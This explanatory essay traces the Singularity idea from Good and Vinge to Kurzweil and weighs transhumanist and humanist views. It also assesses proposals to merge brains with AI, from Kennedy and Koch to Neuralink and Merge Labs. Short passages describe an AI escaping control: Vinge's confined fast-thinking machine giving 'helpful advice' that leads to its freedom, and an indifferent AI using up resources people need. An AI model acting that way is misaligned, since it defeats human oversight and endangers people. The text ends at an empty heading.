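# Transhumanists, Humanists and Brain Research: The Dispute over the Singularity and a Robot Apocalypse

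## What the Singularity is, and how brain research entered the dispute

The Singularity is a predicted time when machine or machine-enhanced intelligence so far exceeds present human intelligence that nobody can foresee what comes next. Some people who take the prediction seriously expect catastrophe. Others think people can survive by enhancing their brains or joining them to machines. Humanist critics object to remaking human beings at all, and some brain researchers doubt that brains work the way these forecasts require.

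The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point where a quantity grows without limit and the equations stop giving usable answers. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, about technology approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress at a faster pace. Superhuman minds became part of the idea a few years later.

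### Good's argument

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any engineer could. If people had managed to design such a machine, it should be able to design one better than itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

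The first such machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". At least one online collection of Good's sayings omits this condition, which makes the promise unconditional.

Good overstated his case when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by one unit, and each later redesign yields *r* times the gain of the one before. The total gain is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … If *r* is one half, the total never passes 2 and improvement levels off. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's machine is by definition a better designer than people are, but that doesn't determine *r* or how long each round takes. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about a decade ago, 29% thought the explosion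 argument likely to be broadly correct, 50% thought it unlikely, and the rest called it about even. Those answers predate nearly all of today's AI systems, so they are better evidence that the argument is contestable than of what the field now believes.

Brain research was part of the argument from the start. Good held that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, so he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how brains hold meanings. The theory modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the "cell assembly", a group of nerve cells that come to fire together and so represent a thing or a thought. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His guess about the circuitry was a good one, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, but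 engineers built them without a finished theory of the brain.

Good wrongly thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. But in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already allowed that an explosion might lead either to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Researchers now call that problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

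### Vinge's essay and its second route

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

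Vinge expected the change to be fast, reasoning by analogy. Natural selection solves problems by testing solutions on living animals over generations. Humans run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run those simulations much faster still would surpass us roughly as much as we surpass other animals, and our models of the future would then stop working. Vinge considered this the essence of the Singularity, and abundant technology without superhuman minds would not qualify.

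He did not think anyone could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, and a country that bans one lets somebody else get it first. He also doubted that the machine could be confined. He compared it to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He doubted that building strict rules into the machine would work either, since rules tight enough to be safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals.

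Vinge's forecast depended on computer hardware catching up with the brain, and he acknowledged that a fact about brains could prove him wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants put parity ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than the usual estimates assume, which could leave the machines of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, we might never see a Singularity.

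Vinge's essay lists four routes to superhuman intelligence, and this list is the part that matters most for the dispute over brain implants. A computer might wake up, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces might become so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman, or biology might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called improving people through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. He thought it "a much easier road" than pure AI, because in human beings evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

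Many of his proposals were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better decision software, and using the internet as a joint human and machine tool. But he also considered wiring computers to brains. He thought a link of even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, and his only suggestion was to have the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was forming, starting with animals.

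Vinge had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he could not conclude that it was. Enhanced individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and humans have evolved to compete over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might even be kinder than an enhanced person. People who now recommend enhancement as the answer to dangerous AI are arguing against a doubt that Vinge's essay raised.

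Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the best-known dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He distinguishes the Singularity from human-level AI, which he expects sixteen years earlier. He gets his dates by extending trends past the arrival of superhuman minds, where Vinge thought forecasting breaks down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out this conflict in 2007.

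People have since used the word even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That may be a fair description of AI progress, but it is not what Vinge meant, so it helps to check which sense is meant when the word appears in the news.

### What "robot apocalypse" means

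A robot apocalypse is a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Films show it as an uprising of conscious, resentful machines, but it need not involve robots, since software can act through networks and the people who use them. Permanent loss of control counts even if everybody survives. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the worst outcome, and asked readers to consider the various ways people treat animals.

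The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that a powerful AI would be indifferent to people, not that it would hate them. People need scarce resources to live, and an AI whose goals differ from ours may use the same resources for something else. The institute dismissed the "robot rebellion" as science fiction because the idea assumes that machines would resent low status as primates do. It did not claim to know when an intelligence explosion would come or whether it would go badly. Unlike Vinge, who focused on hardware trends, it expected the obstacle to be missing insight about software.

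### Transhumanists and humanists

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the biological limits of body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, but with a different meaning. He wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself" through education, better towns, population policy and techniques of spiritual development. The essay does not mention implants or thinking machines. Huxley thought that humanity could reach an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, and later transhumanists kept that ambition.

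Technology became part of transhumanism with the movement's charter, *The Transhumanist Declaration*, in which Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) looked forward to overcoming ageing, "cognitive shortcomings" and involuntary suffering. They wanted individuals to have wide choice over techniques for improving memory and concentration, extending life, and much else. (The wording in circulation is a revision that the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the 22 drafters. In an email of April 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) gave a one-sentence version for use in conversation, saying that we "can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". Whether we can is a question about brains and bodies that brain researchers are the people to test, but whether we should is a moral question that no experiment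 will settle.

Humanism has a longer history and a looser meaning. Here it means the view that human beings roughly as they are should remain the measure of value and stay in charge of their own affairs. Its secular form has an organised movement, which Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022) traces to long traditions of reasoning about meaning and ethics, interwoven with the rise of modern science. Secular humanists in this broad sense need not oppose enhancement. Huxley was one, and according to the educational website Understanding Humanism, he praised the word "humanist" in 1956, a year before his essay on transhumanism appeared.

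The religious form was stated prominently in May 2026, when Leo XIV (2026) devoted his first encyclical, a papal letter on doctrine titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, to safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. One of its headings, listed in Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo issues 1st encyclical* (2026), is "The authentic 'more than human': grace and Christian humanism". So the pope does not reject the wish to be more than one is, but he thinks the way to fulfil it is grace. Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* highlights the passages on enhancement, in which the pope says that a person's dignity does not depend on his capacities and that he should not come to see himself as "a project to be optimized".

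### Two questions that people run together

Whether superhuman AI will turn out well and whether human beings should be open to redesign are separate questions, and an answer to one does not commit anyone to an answer to the other. The usual picture, in which transhumanists hope for the Singularity and humanists dread it, conflates them.

| | In favour of redesigning human beings | Against redesigning human beings |
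|---|---|---|
| **Hopeful about superhuman AI** | Kurzweil | No clear holder; Good's argument of 1965 comes nearest |
| **Wary of AI** | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Leo XIV |

The lower left cell contradicts the usual picture most. Bostrom helped to draft the transhumanists' charter, and his *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than almost any other book to make danger from AI a respectable subject. Anders Sandberg, who also helped to draft the charter, spent years studying threats to human survival at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky co-wrote a 2025 book on superhuman AI called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He is also a transhumanist, and argued in a 2007 essay that anyone who consistently values life and health, with no upper limit, is already one too. The concern extends beyond these three. In the charter, Baily and colleagues warned of realistic scenarios in which humanity loses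 most or all of what it values, and listed reducing existential risks among their urgent priorities.

Someone who thinks of the brain as a mechanism that technology can improve will easily believe that a machine could surpass it. If they also expect an enormously better future, they have more to lose if an uncontrolled AI arrives before it.

Leo XIV fits his cell in the table with some qualification. He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", as quoted in *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026), and according to OSV News' report *Magnifica Humanitas*, he defends, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI. But he gives no verdict on AI as a whole. The dangers he stresses are unemployment, power in a few private hands, and weapons that choose their targets, all harms that people do to one another with AI. Yudkowsky's worry is different,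 and the table's lower row doesn't show that difference.

The upper right cell is hard to fill because it requires someone who welcomes machines far cleverer than any human but wants humans to stay as they are. Good's argument is compatible with this position, since it depends on a docile machine and not on altered people, but it includes no objection to altering them. The position may be uncomfortable to hold because unchanged people could stay in charge of much more capable machines only if the machines were docile.

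Hope and fear share a form, which Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, explains by comparison with religious apocalypses. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both describe a deeply flawed present world, an approaching break in history that human choice cannot stop, and a new world in which the saved have purified bodies. In the modern books, evolution or exponential progress takes the place of God, and uploading a mind to a computer replaces resurrection. Geraci wrote mainly about the hopeful books, but his comparison extends easily to the fearful ones, because apocalypses always had the damned as well as the saved, and the plot stays the same whoever is in each group. This shared plot explains why the two sides understand each other so easily, but it has no bearing on whether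 their forecasts are true. Leo XIV's preferred image, of Nehemiah's people rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem piece by piece, is the least apocalyptic.

### How brain researchers took it up

The route that Vinge called intelligence amplification relies on an existing device, the brain–computer interface (BCI), or brain–machine interface, which reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. To read signals, the device uses electrodes to pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells, and a program called a decoder translates the pattern into a command for a cursor, a speech synthesiser or an artificial limb. The user sees or feels the result and adjusts. To write signals, the device stimulates nerve cells to produce an artificial sensation. The electrodes can sit on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside the brain tissue. Scalp electrodes are safe but yield little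 information, while electrodes inside the tissue provide the best signal and carry the highest medical risk.

*Augmentation of Brain Function* (Lebedev, Opris and Casanova, 2018) introduced the collection of papers that brought this field and the Singularity together. The three neuroscientists had edited the collection for the *Frontiers* family of journals. It contained 148 articles by more than 600 authors and had over 1.3 million online views by the time of the editorial. They sorted the material by three ideas: decoding information from brain activity; augmenting the brain by stimulating it with currents, light or drugs; and imagined radical improvements of individuals and mankind, including brain-to-brain communication and the "immortality of consciousness". The editors call this last group "futuristic", and it shares the third volume with clinical applications and ethics.

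The Singularity belongs to the "futuristic" group. The editors mention it in one sentence, about an article in which the neurologist Philip Kennedy argued that better interfaces could help mankind cope with the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. (This definition is less demanding than Vinge's, and closer to what Kurzweil predicts for 2029 than to what he predicts for 2045.) The group also includes a proposal for a "global brain" linking many people, and an experiment on rats. Researchers recorded activity from the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories, while a "donor" rat did a difficult memory task. They passed the signal through a mathematical model and delivered it by electrical stimulation to a second rat, which used it to perform the task. The group therefore contains both laboratory results and pure speculation.

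None of the collection's ten most viewed articles is about the Singularity, so it would be wrong to cite the collection as evidence that 600 scientists take the idea seriously. The ten articles cover topics such as the hazards of "smart drugs" for young brains, the role of sleep in memory, and flaws in how researchers test electrical stimulation. One is titled *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*.

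The editors were hopeful. They reported a consensus that artificial components can improve brain performance and that practical uses would come in the not-too-distant future, though people who write for a collection on brain augmentation are not a neutral sample. But Lebedev and colleagues also called the low information transfer rate of existing interfaces (the amount of information a person can send through one in a given time) a "pressing issue", and wrote that brain implants had not yet fulfilled their promise because of problems with safety and durability.

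## The case for joining human brains to machines

People want to join human brains to machines for different reasons. Ray Kurzweil wants larger minds. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argued in 2017 that people may have to merge with AI to keep it under control. Merging means joining a human brain to AI so closely that the two work as one mind. Sam Altman, in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, called merging our best hope of avoiding a conflict with AI. The neurologist Philip Kennedy (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*, proposed enhancing people early enough that machines never overtake them. The neuroscientist Christof Koch called for much the same in 2017.

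These people all recommend better brain implants, but their reasons and plans differ. Kurzweil's reason would still hold if superhuman AI proved harmless, but Musk's would not. Kennedy's plan fails if superhuman AI arrives before good implants do, while Kurzweil's could still succeed.

### Kurzweil's larger neocortex

People use the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for perception, language and reasoning. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil described it as a hierarchy of pattern recognizers. Units at the bottom pick out the strokes of a letter, units above them pick out letters and words, and units much higher up recognize a joke or a proof. He thinks the same basic unit repeats at every level. If so, enlarging a mind means adding units at the top, and these could run on computers in the cloud.

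Kurzweil proposed connecting the brain to the cloud with computers no bigger than a red blood cell, which would reach the brain through the bloodstream. Kennedy complained that Kurzweil gave no meaningful date for this. Kurzweil has since named the 2030s, and R&D World reports that he expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold" by 2045.

Kurzweil also argues from evolution. Our ancestors' neocortex grew, and they acquired language, art and science, which no ape with a smaller one could have imagined wanting. A second enlargement might bring abilities that we are equally unable to imagine. That is a good reason to be curious about a larger neocortex. But nobody has built the device, and the argument works only if the added units would do what the biological ones do.

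Kurzweil thinks the Singularity will largely consist of humans merging with machines, so he does not see merging as a defence against it. The subtitle of his 2005 book is *When Humans Transcend Biology*.

### Merging to survive

At the World Government Summit in Dubai in 2017, Musk said he expected biological and digital intelligence to merge more closely over time. He thought the main obstacle was the speed of the connection between them, especially for information leaving the brain. (Most people can read much faster than they can type.) He said a fast enough interface would help bring about a symbiosis of human and machine, and might solve the problems of controlling AI and keeping people useful beside it. The passage appears in *Киборги уже существуют* ("Cyborgs already exist"), a collection of his statements by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

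Altman made a similar recommendation. He argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he wanted "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. He guessed that without a successful merge, people would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a bigger one and is then no longer needed.

Neither man set the argument out in steps. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

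1. Someone will build AI far more capable than any unaided human, and nobody can prevent it. (A claim about AI.)
2. If that AI stays separate from people, its aims will conflict with theirs, and the people will lose. (AI.)
3. Engineers can join a brain to an AI so closely that the two work as one mind, and the main obstacle is the speed of the connection. (Brains.)
4. The joined mind will be able to hold its own against AI that has no human in it. (Brains and AI.)
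5. The person's aims will govern the joined mind. (Brains and AI.)
6. Living on as part of such a mind counts as survival, and is better than any alternative still open. (Values.)

Therefore people should develop the interfaces that merging requires.

Altman supported premise 1 with the principle that a scientific advance eventually happens unless physics forbids it. The principle allows for delay, and someone who thinks governments could hold back superhuman AI for fifty years has less reason to hurry into a merge. His support for premise 2 relies on the strong assumption that AI will want to be dominant, but the premise could be true without it. As the Singularity Institute argued, an AI that is indifferent to people could still use up what they need to live.

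Premise 4 gets the least attention and may be the weakest. Joining some people to some AI systems leaves other AI systems unconnected, and those can operate without waiting for a human brain. Altman's single team would solve this problem if every powerful AI belonged to it, but a programme of brain implants does nothing to bring that about.

Altman's essay also contains awkward evidence on premise 5. He believed that the merge had already started, because phones direct what we do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines determine what we think. If these are early cases of merging, the machines are steering the people, and Altman admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do.

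How demanding premise 6 is depends on the kind of merge, and Altman used the word for very different things. He counted electrodes in the brain as one form and becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as another. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a critical article in The Nation from July 2026, quotes his 2016 description of "the full-on-crazy version", in which people upload their brains to the cloud. He said he would love that version. A chatbot friendship leaves the person intact but does not support premises 3 to 5, while it is doubtful whether a person would survive an upload.

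A milder version of the argument doesn't predict a fight. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay by a policy writer, argues that people will struggle to keep a "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of man and machine. Kyriazis (2015), in *Systems neuroscience in focus*, tried to give this idea a formal basis in the law of requisite variety, formulated by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in the 1950s. Suppose 100 different disturbances can hit a system, and each calls for its own response. A controller with only 10 responses can't reduce the number of different outcomes below 100/10 = 10. To hold the system to a single outcome, it needs all 100. Kyriazis inferred that as our surroundings become more technological, people must keep raising their brain function, mostly by using technology or merging with it.

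Ashby's law gives the case for joining brains to machines less support than Kyriazis's version of it suggests. He stated it as a requirement that the controller have more states than the system it controls, but a thermostat with two states can manage a room whose air has countless states, because only the temperature matters. The law also doesn't require the controller's responses to be stored in the brain, so instruments, software and institutions outside the skull count as much as anything inside it.

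### Kennedy's hybrid

Kennedy wanted to delay or prevent the Singularity by keeping people "one step ahead of intelligent computers". He imagined someone with total and instant memory, access to all information, unlimited powers of calculation and instant communication with anybody. He argued that this person would be superior to any computer intelligence then in existence. He also asked whether the person would be superior to the computers Kurzweil predicted, but did not answer the question.

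In a hybrid of brain and computer, the computer supplies the perfect memory, fast calculation and instant communication. A computer with no brain attached already has these abilities, so the hybrid stays ahead only as long as the brain can do something valuable that the computer can't.

Kennedy's route to the hybrid starts from an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease, in which surgeons place electrodes in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. He expected electrodes for recording and stimulation to keep improving until surgeons could fully equip the brain with them, mainly over the cortex of both hemispheres but also in deeper structures. These electrodes would carry all the essential inputs and outputs.

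At that point, Kennedy reasoned, the person no longer needs a body, which will age and fall ill anyway. A brain needs blood and cerebrospinal fluid to bring it oxygen and nutrients and remove its waste, and miniature artificial organs might do that job. The brain would control a robotic shell that housed it and the organs. Kennedy had already described such a conversion in *2051*, a short novel published under a pseudonym, in which a loving couple explores the universe afterward. He insisted that these beings would keep their human status.

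Kennedy also raised the main difficulties. One is that too much information might overwhelm the brain. He pointed to experiments in which monkeys received artificial sensations through electrodes in the cortex. The monkeys could not interpret the signals at first, but they gradually learned to use them as a new sense and then picked up new discrimination tasks faster. He also suggested sending each kind of signal to the region that normally handles it, so that artificial eyes would feed the visual cortex.

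Neither remedy would let a brain hold all knowledge, so Kennedy proposed storing it in attached computers or the cloud. The person would look things up, perhaps much as people now use Google. Anyone with a phone can already do that, so the implant's advantage would be speed. How much faster it was would depend on information transfer rates, which are low, a problem Lebedev and colleagues called pressing. Kennedy admitted that nobody knew enough about the brain to say where downloaded information should enter it, or whether the person would be conscious of it.

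Another difficulty is where new brains would come from once everybody has given up their body. Banked sperm and ova could develop in "baby factories", but Kennedy's response to that idea is "Ugh!" Without new brains, the last old ones would die and the robots would take over, so Kurzweil would be right, but later than he predicted. Kennedy proposes regrowing whole human bodies and brains so that people can reproduce as they do now.

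This is the flimsiest part of the paper. He cites a review of how vertebrates regenerate appendages and an article on the ethical and clinical challenges of deep brain stimulation, but neither subject is close to regrowing a human brain. If people could regrow their bodies, they also wouldn't need a shell to escape ageing. And a newly grown brain would not contain the old one's memories, so it is unclear who would have survived.

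Kennedy's most serious concern was that enhanced people would dominate everyone else. He wrote that governments would want superior beings as soldiers and police, and that they already know a great deal about what people do and think because they have access to their communications. Together, these could lead to "total domination of the native population". He answered in one sentence that the hybrid should be available to everyone. He didn't explain who would make governments share such a weapon when, by his own account, they would have good reason to keep it to themselves.

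Kennedy confuses two of Kurzweil's predictions, and the mistake matters to the plan. He says that Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that AI would equal human intelligence by 2045, called that event the Singularity, and then moved the date up to 2029 in his 2012 book. But Kurzweil had already predicted human-level AI for 2029 in the 2005 book. He predicted the Singularity for 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

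Kennedy thought that his hybrid would delay the 2045 event, "though perhaps not Kurzweil's revised date of 2029". But he wanted to stop machines from matching and then overtaking humans, so his deadline on Kurzweil's schedule is 2029, which by his own estimate he would probably miss. Even success would prevent only one kind of Singularity. A population of brains with unlimited memory and calculation would count as superhuman intelligence by Vinge's third route, and ordinary people could predict its actions no better than those of a machine.

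### Koch's crash program and Horgan's objection

Koch, who then directed the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, made a shorter case in the *Wall Street Journal*. The science journalist John Horgan quoted it at length and attacked it in Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* Koch thought methods that work through the skull, such as magnetic stimulation, were insufficient. He argued that boosting brain power requires monitoring and controlling individual neurons, which for now takes surgery. He expected that future implants would let people acquire "novel skills and facts without even trying", and that direct links between neurons would meld two or more brains into a single conscious mind. He wanted a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap and durable devices.

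Being outsmarted was not his only worry. He told Horgan that automation might put 3.5 million American drivers out of work. He also imagined a stock-picking program that holds shares in weapons makers and goads people into war, only to maximize its return and not to rule the world. A brain implant is an odd remedy for either problem, since unemployed drivers need an income and the trading program needs a better specification.

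Horgan replied that hackers and governments might break into an implant as they break into phones, and he complained that Koch had ignored the danger. His main objection was that nobody is close to doing what Koch describes. Researchers had tried brain technologies on mental illness for more than half a century with little success. Joining neural tissue reliably to computers would also require understanding the neural code, the rules by which patterns of activity in nerve cells carry perceptions, memories and thoughts.

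Horgan's strongest source on the neural code was Koch, who had told him over a decade earlier that brains very probably have no code as simple or universal as DNA's. The code for hearing differs from the code for smell, partly because speech sounds change within a tiny fraction of a second while smells come and go slowly. Koch had said there may be no universal principle except that brains are very adaptive and keep "inventing new codes as necessary".

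Koch's defenders can answer that engineers can use a neural code without understanding it. To build a decoder, they ask a person to imagine moving a cursor towards a target, record the activity of the nerve cells, and fit a program that links the patterns to the targets. They don't have to know why a pattern goes with a particular movement. Better AI should extend the method, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts software that can interpret a user's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". Engineers likewise built artificial neural networks without the theory of the brain that Good thought they would need.

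The brain can also do some of the translation itself. Kennedy's monkeys learned to interpret a signal that no one had converted into their neural code. Horgan quoted Koch's remark about brains inventing new codes as a reason for doubt, but on this reading it supports the case for joining brains to machines.

A blog post at Discover magazine, written around 2011, suggests another way around the problem. Engineers could add only what computers do well, such as memory, data analysis and calculation, and leave imagination and creativity to the brain, so nobody would need to understand how those work. The post gives the example of chess, in which a human with a computer could at the time beat either one alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, so the example now supports people who fear being left behind.

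The decoder reply answers Horgan's objection for some of what Koch wanted, such as implants that send out commands or add a sense that the user trains, but not for instant downloads and melded minds. A decoder can learn because the engineers know which target the person was aiming at, and a monkey can learn because it finds out whether it chose correctly. Nobody can check in the same way whether a pattern of activity is the one that makes up a knowledge of Portuguese in a particular brain. The monkeys also had to practise, whereas Koch promised learning without trying.

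### Is enhancement anything new?

The psychologist Vincent Clark (2014), in *The ethical, moral, and pragmatic rationale for brain augmentation*, replies to people who find joining brains to machines repellent that humans have always augmented themselves. We are born without claws or fur, but we use our brain, which makes up about 2% of the body's mass and takes over 20% of its energy, to invent what we lack, including clothes, farming, writing and mathematics. If people lost all their augmentations and could not replace them, most would soon die. Clark sees brain stimulation as the latest in a long series of augmentations.

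He recognizes that learning to write changes the brain only as any learning does, whereas what he calls neuroenhancement acts on the nervous system directly. He doesn't think this difference matters much morally. His history of tools can't settle the matter alone, because someone who disagrees with him about the difference can accept the whole history and still refuse an implant.

Clark's strongest argument addresses the worry that enhancement would start an arms race in which everybody has to take part to stay competitive. He concedes that this "may have some basis in fact", but compares enhancement to literacy. People who can't read do badly in a society where most others can, but nobody concludes that we should abolish reading. If some form of brain augmentation proved as beneficial, he argues, it would be just as unreasonable to deny it to everyone for the sake of the few who can't or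 won't use it.

The comparison with literacy works if an implant is worth having even when everybody else has one. If the benefit is only an edge over colleagues, it disappears once everyone has the implant, leaving the expense and the surgical risk. Clark allows that added safety risks would complicate matters, and he says researchers should try simpler, cheaper and safer methods first. He favours passing a weak current through the scalp from a nine-volt battery, and he notes that implanting electrodes deep in the brain has killed some patients. Citing him in favour of brain surgery on healthy people goes well beyond what he argued.

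Clark also makes his own survival argument, which doesn't depend on AI. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that reliance on modern technology might end in our destruction. Clark answers that people owe their success to intelligence, so more of it should help them reduce pollution, manage resources and find alternatives to war. More intelligence might help, but human intelligence also produced the nuclear weapons that he says we should ban.

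In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted the arms race that others had worried about. According to a POLITICO report reposted by SoylentNews (2026), he told the audience in Vancouver that someone they worked with would get an implant first. They would hold out for a while, as they had with the smartphone, and then give in, because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with".

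This is a plausible account of what would happen if implants gave healthy people a large advantage at work, but it gives no reason to think that they will. Implants would also be hard to try and hard to give up, unlike smartphones, because they require brain surgery.

Phoenix bases a larger argument on biology. According to the software service Recall's summary of the talk, separate living things have several times stopped competing and joined to form a new whole. About two billion years ago, one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that powers complex cells. Phoenix thinks humans and AI are about to join in the same way, and his slogan is that we should "eat the AI".

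Biologists recognize such events as major transitions in evolution. But John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who made the idea well known, observed that after a transition the parts can typically reproduce only as members of the whole, as mitochondria do inside cells. An AI whose makers can copy it onto any suitable computer isn't bound to its human partner in that way, so the comparison fails on the point that was meant to be reassuring. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, objected to the broader claim that humans must merge with AI for the species to survive. She told POLITICO that the logic struck her as "very twisted".

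### Neuralink and Merge Labs

Musk still holds the survival view. In *Boosting your brain with a chip carries a price*, a Bloomberg column from early 2026, Olson reports that Musk presents making more Neuralink chips as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. Kommersant reports that on 31 December 2025 he announced large-scale production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) quotes him as saying in January that implants would at some point go beyond repair to "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically". He promised a new version with three times the capability by the end of the year. Neuralink hopes to put implants in healthy people by 2030, according to the Ukrainian report UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*.

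His predicted dates should be treated with caution. In 2019 he hoped to have a device in a human being by the end of 2020, but the first operation took place on 28 January 2024. Two years later Neuralink had 21 trial participants, most of them paralysed. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE* magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, as having AI "fused right into his brain". By Vance's own account, however, the device reads signals from the motor cortex so that Arbaugh can move a cursor. This has changed Arbaugh's life, but it is far from merging a human mind with a machine.

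Olson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or a similar technology can augment their intelligence while their brains are still developing. Vinge had a similar idea but wanted to start with animals.

Altman's position has shifted more than Musk's. In 2017 he saw merging as our best chance, but by 2025 he treated it as a personal choice. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with the claim that "the takeoff has started", which the blogger thezvi quotes and disputes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman's essay includes brain interfaces among the wonders that advanced AI might bring, and he expected some people to plug in and many to go on living much as before. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". If OpenAI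 and its rivals build only tools, they will not create a second species, and premise 2 of the survival argument fails.

Altman is nevertheless a co-founder of Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) quotes its aim of combining biological intelligence with AI through interfaces safe enough for anyone to use. Altman has said that he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer, but that he wouldn't have anything implanted in his own head. Unsurprisingly, the company wants to avoid implants in brain tissue.

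Merge plans to replace electrodes with ultrasound and proteins. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain, while the electrodes of existing implants reach a few millimetres. But it doesn't touch the neurons, so its signal is weaker. Merge therefore wants to give neurons proteins that change with the cell's activity in a way ultrasound can detect. Sumner Norman, one of the founders, claimed a resolution of a hundred microns in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. A cube of cortex that size holds dozens of neurons, so the proteins would have to add a lot of detail before anyone could meet Koch's standard of listening to neurons one at a time.

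Most of this technology doesn't exist in a usable form. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but according to Core Memory, no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another founder, acknowledged "a lot of scientific risk".

Blania's reasons for trying are closer to Kurzweil's than to Musk's. He calls a brain interface "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), because it would make very capable AI meaningful to us and widen our experience of the world. Norman adds that restoring lost functions and creating new ones "live on a continuum", since the same devices can do both. That may be true of the devices, but a paralysed patient and a healthy customer stand to gain very different amounts from the same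 operation. Merge Labs says it thinks about its work "in decades rather than years". That pace is reasonable for a company that hopes to enrich people's lives, but it is far too slow to rescue them from a takeoff that Altman believes is under way.

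## The case that AI will end in catastrophe

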